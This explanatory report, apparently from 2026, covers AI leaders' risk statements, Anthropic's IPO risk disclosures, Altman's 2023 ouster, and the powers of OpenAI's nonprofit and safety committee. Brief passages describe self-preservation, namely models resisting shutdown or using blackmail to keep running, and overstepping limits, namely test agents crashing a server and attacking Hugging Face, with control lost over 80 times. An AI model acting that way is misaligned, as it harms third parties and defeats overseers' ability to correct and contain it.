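In a post on 14 September, Altman wrote that AI could go very badly if humans lost control of the future or if power became concentrated in a single person or company, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman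 Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

Leaders at Microsoft and Meta have taken different positions. Suleyman, who moved to Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI division, announced in late 2025 that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within limits people set. He told Bloomberg that the company would stop developing a system that might escape human control. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited a delay to one of Meta's own models. A leader can therefore oppose an industry-wide slowdown and still say his company should sometimes wait.

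### Safety above profit

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". In November he added that the company had several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead. Both claims are about what Anthropic has already done, so outsiders can at least look for cases that confirm or contradict them.

OpenAI's version is more dramatic but harder to check, because it sets no threshold that would show when the company had broken its promise. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would sooner abandon superintelligence for good than let humanity lose control of its future. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted with some sarcasm that in the same post they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA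 a las personas* observes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should fall, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

OpenAI proposed measuring progress towards a limit by perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI considers it the closest thing to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own scores. But Pachocki conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

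### Paying the cost alone

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step it would take on its own, which was to admit outside evaluators. The rest of his plan depended on other companies and governments. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two more unilateral steps he announced in November. Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

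Amodei still called a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he believes this, or why he expects Anthropic would notice if it were false. The complaint seems right, because the promise to stop has little force until Amodei says what evidence would change his mind.

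OpenAI also says that it made a sacrifice on its own by pausing work on its most capable models in September. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself when necessary, but that it cannot solve the problem without international coordination. Altman and Brockman made the related complaint that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards.

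Leaders who refuse to stop unless others do may still be sincere about the risk. If everyone else carries on, one company's halt might barely reduce the risk, and it would remove a relatively careful developer from the front. But every company can give this reason, and executives who fear a catastrophe would say much the same thing as those who only claim to.

Asking for a binding law is a better signal, because the law would apply to the company that asked for it. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test models and have the power to block their training or release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. OpenAI's November proposal relies on agreement among the companies and gives governments no specific role, although Pachocki had suggested in September that voluntary frameworks might need to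 become mandatory standards. Even so, a company risks little by supporting a strict law if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

### What their employees say

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that concern is widespread among staff. Amodei also uses the phrase "pacing the frontier" for the goal of his September plan. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the letter, so it is not much help in finding out where staff and leaders differ.

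Individual employees have been blunter. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and warned that frontier laboratories were "gambling with our lives". One of his former colleagues then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. Amodei's 25 per cent isn't directly comparable because it covers a wider range of disasters, but both men plainly think the risk is large, though the researcher who resigned drew a different conclusion about how to respond to it.

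### What Anthropic told its investors

A company may be liable to investors for a false or misleading prospectus, whereas there is little risk in publishing a vague essay. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, about six weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250.

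In the risk section of its IPO prospectus, Anthropic treats catastrophic risk as real, as its chief executive does. It wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies built and ran it without enough safeguards and oversight. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights its warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to keep themselves running. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also told investors it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

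Amodei's essay describes a swarm of agents that could take over the internet within a year. The prospectus instead emphasizes the risk to Anthropic's business. It says that if models improve too quickly for safety measures to keep up, this could lead to safety incidents, regulation or damage to Anthropic's reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". It also lists a disaster at another company as a risk, because the public backlash might reach Anthropic.

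The widest gap concerns recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in a September essay that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that it is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. These positions do not flatly contradict each other, because the law Amodei wants would prevent *full* self-improvement, and a company could automate much of its research and stop short of that. But an investor would probably conclude that Anthropic has to pursue self-improvement, which a reader of the essay might well think nobody should do.

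Mowshowitz also objects that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made a broader criticism, telling CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability might outpace safety.

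Securities law explains much of the filing's wording. Companies must disclose the risks to their business, and Jay Ritter, a professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that they commonly list many. Before the filing, The State of AI, an industry publication, argued that risk factors exist to warn investors that they could lose money, and that lawyers have no standard language for a danger whose main harm is not financial. It predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in more familiar terms, and Anthropic largely did. Omitting the danger would also have been risky, because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had already described it publicly.

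Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present itself as an ordinary company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value its shares less because it is a public benefit corporation. The company was still open about its mission. In their letter in the prospectus, the founders call it "a deeply values-driven organization", and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company's claim to take a "different approach from that of a typical company".

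The legal explanation accounts for the dry language about extinction, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that Anthropic played down what it would sacrifice for safety, because risk factors are meant to cover things like lost revenue. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, the prospectus did say that the company had recently delayed training a new model "for more than a month", and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Mowshowitz is therefore right about the emphasis, but Anthropic did warn investors that it might put safety ahead of their returns.

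The delay in the prospectus is the same one that Amodei presented five weeks later as an example of responsible leadership. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic described it to investors as a risk and to everyone else as a virtue, though both descriptions can be true. The post also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders cannot audit the delay. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. By that reasoning, the prospectus is better evidence of the delay than Amodei's essay.

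### Whether the concern is marketing

Sceptics argue that these warnings are easy to make and make the product sound powerful. Tech Trenches says it has heard the same message since 2019. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. Some people in Silicon Valley accuse him of exaggerating the danger to strengthen Anthropic's position, according to Delo.ua's *CEO Anthropic розкрив ризики ШІ та підходи до безпечного використання моделей*, a Ukrainian report on a 2025 television interview. He replied that people could already check some of his claims, but that whether others proved right would depend on the future.

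Amodei's own account supports part of the sceptics' case. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He sees this as a way to make competitors behave better, and it may well be. But it also means a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire, whether or not the company has earned it. Investors didn't seem to mind the caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it's hard to say how much the essay contributed.

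Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the crudest version of the theory, that talk of catastrophe is mainly a way to sell shares. If it were, Anthropic would have had every reason to emphasize catastrophe in the prospectus, but its critics complain that it played the risk down. Warnings could still help the company attract staff and customers, or persuade governments to write rules that suit it.

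A stronger reply is that Legg's interview, Altman's blog post and Amodei's research on risk all came years before ChatGPT or Claude existed, so none of these men can have invented the fear to promote a chatbot. They probably do believe the risk is real. This early record is much weaker evidence of how they would weigh the risk against a fortune or a lead over a rival, because they had neither at the time. Musk has been warning about AI since at least 2014, but when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Musk gave a three-word answer and made no commitment on behalf of xAI.

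## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four lost their seats. Some of those three had ties to the AI safety community, so people often treat the episode as proof that safety-minded directors are powerless against a popular chief executive. Whether it proves that depends on why the board dismissed Altman and why it then gave in. The people involved have given several accounts of both, some under oath.

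### The six directors and their powers

Three of the directors were founders who also worked at the company: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. By 2023 Sutskever was also leading a team researching how to align systems much smarter than people.

The other three were independent and held no shares. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She was also on the board of a British charity central to the effective altruism movement. Helen Toner, who joined in 2021, worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI policy. She had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant to OpenAI had given Holden Karnofsky a board seat. Toner is the only one of the six who would clearly pass the strict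 rule for a safety background.

The board had nine members earlier in 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left that year. According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until those departures left Altman's friends without an obvious majority on the board.

The board's legal position was strong. OpenAI's announcement of the dismissal described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" (OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft and the other investors had put money into a business the nonprofit controlled and had no vote on who ran it. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes were therefore enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him and Brockman from the board.

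### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he had been fired. The board announced the decision shortly afterwards and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It expected Brockman to stay at the company after giving up the chair, but he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted reports of three more departures that day, including Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI. Altman therefore had support from the start even among some of the people responsible for assessing danger.

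Microsoft had received little notice. Over the weekend it and other investors, including the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Thrive was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Altman organised from his San Francisco house, in what he later called a "sort of government-in-exile" (The New Yorker, 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*). On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign, but they let the deadline pass.

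The board also talked to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the two companies briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He remembered that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended. This account relies on one participant's memory two years later, but it helps explain why some OpenAI staff saw the dismissal as a takeover by a rival faction.

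On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati was trying to bring Altman and Brockman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.

Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Microsoft's offer made this threat credible, because the staff could leave together and continue much the same work. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

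The letter is a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman. When an interviewer asked him in 2026 why so many had backed him, he credited a group of people motivated by the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). But many employees who backed him also stood to lose money if the share sale collapsed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit that she had signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

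OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman made some concessions. He accepted an investigation into his conduct, and neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back at first.

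None of the three directors had a background in AI safety. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) reports interviews with governance advisers who thought the board was too small and needed more AI expertise. One of them also advised the board to show "unequivocal support" for Altman. This advice was sensible if the aim was to calm the company, but it was hard to reconcile with the board's recent promise to investigate him. In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board and three new directors were added.

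### The board's reasons

The directors said in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no examples. Days later, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* observed that further official explanations had not made it any clearer why the board had acted. An internal memo ruled out malfeasance, and Shear denied that the board had acted because of a specific disagreement over safety.

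Toner gave her first account in a newspaper interview that December. Fortune (2023) reports that she attributed the decision to dismiss Altman to a lack of trust, not to AI safety, and said the aim was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". She also described a company lawyer's pressure on the directors to resign as an attempt to intimidate them.

In May 2024 she was much more specific. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one, quotes her as saying that Altman had spent years withholding information and in some cases "outright lying to the board". Her examples included:

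- The directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- He repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board. In October 2023 she had published a paper with two colleagues that included some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, and Altman wanted her to leave. McCauley testified that Altman falsely told another director that she wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

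The board's three founders and three independent directors had been unable to agree on replacements for the members who left, so a single seat mattered a great deal. Willison (2023) reproduces an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing allies. On this reading, the independent directors dismissed Altman while they still could. The argument assumes that Sutskever would have voted with Altman, which seems fair for October because he later testified that he had thought Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported her removal. Wanting Toner gone was therefore not in itself a plot against oversight, and the alleged lie to a fellow director is the more serious charge.

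The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had caused the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The first finding deserves more weight because Toner had given much the same explanation three months earlier, and she had no reason to help the people who replaced her. Whether the conduct justified dismissal is a matter of judgement, and outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning because OpenAI never released a written report. The board that hired the firm was also created by the deal that restored Altman.

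### The testimony in Musk's lawsuit

More evidence came out in the spring of 2026, when a jury heard Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's video testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a former director blamed the toxic culture on Altman's deceptions.

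Safety featured more in Toner's and McCauley's accounts than in the early explanations of Altman's dismissal. According to Courthouse News, Toner said that OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety and that safety had lost priority as the for-profit side grew, and McCauley voiced similar concerns.

Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. According to the New Yorker's investigation, whose opening is reprinted in ephektikoi's *Link*, Sutskever also told another director in 2023 that Altman should not have "his finger on the button", which suggests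 that his complaint was not only about management style.

Murati's testimony is the most directly linked to safety. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Sutskever's memo had a section on what appears to be the same incident, involving GPT-4 Turbo. But when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he had not asked the other people involved. He said the experience had taught him that first-hand knowledge is important.

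Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The jury sided with him and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about OpenAI's change into a commercial company, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the 2023 board.

All these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were testifying in a lawsuit brought by the owner of a rival AI company, and were defending a decision that had cost them their board seats. Murati runs a competing company. Sutskever founded one too, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. That makes his testimony against its chief executive somewhat more credible, although his criticisms rest heavily on what Murati told him.

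The accounts agree that the directors had stopped trusting Altman, but they conflict, mainly over whether this had anything to do with safety. Toner's first interview and the law firm's finding suggest it did not, while several of the later examples involve safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors had no objection to any particular model but could no longer rely on what Altman told them, including about safety. Toner gives roughly this explanation in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*. She says the board was not getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing, and that it could not do this without trusting the chief executive.

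### Were the safety directors powerless?

The popular lesson of the episode is that directors who cared about safety fought the chief executive and lost, so giving safety people board seats achieves nothing. It takes three premises to get there:

- The board dismissed Altman because of safety.
- It failed because it lacked power, and not because it used its power badly.
- Other boards would fail in the same way.

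The first premise is at best half true. Safety gave the directors a reason to care whether Altman was honest, but a board with no interest in safety might also have dismissed a chief executive it caught lying. D'Angelo had no safety background and voted with the others. Toner also disagrees with some members of the safety community. In November 2026 she criticised those who call some AI capabilities too dangerous to spread, and said they underestimate society's ability to adapt, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026).

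The board's legal power worked as designed, but the directors prepared poorly. Altman lost his job as soon as four directors agreed, and no court reversed them. However, they had not secured the support of Murati, the executive they put in charge, even though much of the evidence came from her. They did not explain themselves to the staff in any detail, and Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He later said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. If the directors had checked the memo's claims with the people it named, they could have published two or three solid examples on the first day, and many employees might have hesitated before signing the letter.

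The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. If the board had consulted executives and investors first, Altman might have found out and had time to do that or to win over one of the four votes. The board therefore had to choose between preparing properly and keeping the plan secret, and even a more experienced board might not have been able to do both.

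Even a well-prepared board might have failed. The employees held shares whose value depended on a sale that was now in doubt, and Microsoft had offered their leaders jobs. If most of the employees left, the board would govern a company with few staff, while the same people built the same technology at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them. Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Toner was more critical of Murati in a deposition, saying that she was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her own choice would decide it.

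The directors could have held on and let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned them of this, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. In principle she was right, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI go well has no duty to preserve a particular company. Sutskever disagreed that this applied in November 2023, and testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. The board could remove its chief executive or even let the business collapse, but it could not make several hundred people work for somebody else. It failed partly because it prepared badly and partly because any board has limited power over a company whose value lies mostly in its staff.

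The same limit can apply to an ordinary corporate board, such as the chip company Nvidia's. In November 2026 Nvidia parted with its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports about his personal conduct. Investors, Musk and President Trump called for his return, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Industry ‘will be fine’ after Jensen Huang’s ouster from Nvidia*. The board soon reinstated him, and Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* argues that its directors lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's had. The causes differed, but both cases suggest that boards struggle to remove a famous founder whom investors want to keep, whatever the directors' backgrounds.

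Toner still thinks the dismissal was right. When The Verge's podcast Decoder asked her in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she said that of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also said the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, so she wants different structures and more people involved in the decisions. By that standard, replacing Altman with a more honest chief executive would have solved only part of the problem.

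The third premise is the weakest, because dismissing a chief executive is only one of a board's powers. OpenAI's safety committee can now halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its directors. Employees would lose much less from an order to hold back one model than they stood to lose from the 2023 dismissal, since they would keep their chief executive, their jobs and most of the value of their shares. They would therefore have less reason to revolt, and investors less reason to help them. But directors would still depend on managers to tell them what the tests had found, and the 2023 board's troubles began because directors did not believe what they were told.

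## The powers of OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee

When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the new for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation can appoint and remove the Group's directors, and its board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Two state governments oversee these powers. But most of the people who would have to use them also sit on the Group's board, and OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's approval rights.

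### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had grounds to object. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of any nonprofit formed there, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held in his state. After they intervened, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, negotiated for several more months before she agreed not to object. OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Department of Justice (2025), which contains similar conditions in more detail.

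The Foundation received a stake then worth $130 billion, about 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its share has probably shrunk because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. If all of that money bought new shares, the stake would now be about 22 per cent, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against the restructuring. Lawyers at two AI policy nonprofits wrote the campaign's latest report.

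The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N shares, not from the size of this stake. These shares carry the sole power to appoint the Group's directors. They also carry the power to remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove them. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company, or create new shares with a vote on directors.

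California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or a material cut in the Foundation's own rights. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop it. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares, and with them its control.

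The most important condition may be that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against the public purpose.

The rule applies only to matters of "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. Holding back a model that could help hackers clearly qualifies. Many people in the AI safety community think that whether to spend billions on computing power that would bring more dangerous models sooner is also a safety question, but a director could easily treat it as an ordinary investment.

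### What the memorandum gives the committee

Four paragraphs of the California memorandum set out the committee's position:

- Paragraph 8 applies the mission-only rule to everything the committee's members do in that role.
- Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the Foundation and gives it oversight of safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions.
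- Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from being a director of the Group but lets him attend all meetings of its board and board committees.
- Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".

Paragraph 11 adds that the committee can hold back a model even when it has passed the company's "applicable risk thresholds", which are levels of dangerous capability that OpenAI defines in its own policy. Suppose a model scores just below the level at which OpenAI would require extra protection against biological weapons, but the committee thinks the test was too lenient. The committee can hold the model back without showing that anyone broke a rule. Without this clause, managers could object that the model had passed.

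The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, but it doesn't need his permission. The board that created the committee could therefore weaken it after giving notice.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements mainly added outside attention. Before the restructuring, OpenAI could have taken those powers away without telling either state.

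### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, six months after Sam Altman was dismissed as chief executive and then returned (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Paul Nakasone joined in June. Five senior employees also belonged to it, including the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, alongside people who worked for him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

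The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. After the review, it became an independent board oversight committee in September 2024, chaired by Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest.

By November 2025, the committee had four members. All except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that sells the models. Nakasone was one of these three, and the other two were probably D'Angelo and Seligman, who had been on the committee from the start. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members, three of them company directors. If it decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano cannot halt a release unless at least one of those directors votes with them.

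The committee handles more than frontier risk. Kolter told O'Brien that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots' effects on people's mental health. That is a lot for a few part-time directors, particularly when at least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT.

### How a model gets released

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025. The model GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because its capabilities went beyond what the framework had rules for. A release goes through four steps:

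1. OpenAI's staff test the model for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology, cyber attack and AI research, and compare the results with the framework's thresholds. In August they had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the highest level, "Critical", for cyber attack. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this as meaning that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human help.
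2. The Safety Advisory Group, a body inside the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
3. The chief executive, or somebody he delegates, decides whether to release the model.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can ask for more information, require more safeguards or halt the release.

The framework gave little guidance on the safeguards Astra needed. OpenAI had intended to write the requirements for Critical models before it built one, but Not For Private Gain points out that it classified Astra as Critical without first updating the framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent computing overhead.

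OpenAI isolated Astra's testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tightened security around the model itself. But it chose these measures while Astra was already in development, so any committee member who reviewed them had no published standard to compare them with. The power to halt a release regardless of thresholds is most useful in this situation. It is also hard to use well, because the committee has to rely on the company's own staff to judge whether the safeguards will work.

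By the time the committee intervenes, the company has usually paid for the training and the chief executive wants to launch. It is also unclear whether every important model has to go before the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the committee, which could describe anything from compulsory approval to an occasional briefing. Kolter suggested a firmer role when he testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data before a final review.

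### Training and internal use

A model can do damage before its release, and the committee's authority is least clear at that stage. Paragraph 11 mentions measures "up to and including" halting a release, which could mean that the committee can do nothing stronger. Paragraph 9 covers model "development" as well as deployment, so the committee could argue that its approval right extends to training runs and internal tests. That seems the better reading, since training is the main part of developing a model. The contract between the Foundation and the Group would probably settle the question, but outsiders have not seen it.

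The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fell within this grey area, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation and nobody was proposing to release anything. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, and the agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend.

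A committee that only examined finished models would have had no reason to look at any of this, but one that oversaw development should have heard about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told its committee about them, though it said afterwards that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

The Preparedness Framework does apply to internal use. It also requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has suitable safeguards, and in August OpenAI paused a significant share of its work on Astra on those grounds. However, OpenAI wrote the framework for itself and can change it. In May 2026 it published a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which mostly covers models that outsiders can use, to comply with a California law on frontier AI and with European rules. OpenAI risks a penalty of up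 to $1 million for each violation of the California law.

Not For Private Gain describes the narrower document as a sign that OpenAI is less committed to its original promises. The narrower wording could also be cautious drafting, since few companies expose themselves to fines they can avoid. Either way, OpenAI's promises about training and internal use have less legal force than those about release.

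OpenAI has tightened its internal rules since July. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also says it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use that involves tools. The extra reviews let the committee intervene earlier, if it receives the results.

In November 2026, California sued the Foundation and the Group, alleging that they had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that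 an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

No court has ruled on these claims, but the attorney general had accepted the Foundation as the company's overseer only a year before he sued it as a co-defendant. He also complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. The memorandum had promised his office quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about the company's operations. If his account is accurate, that arrangement has not worked well.

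### Overlapping boards

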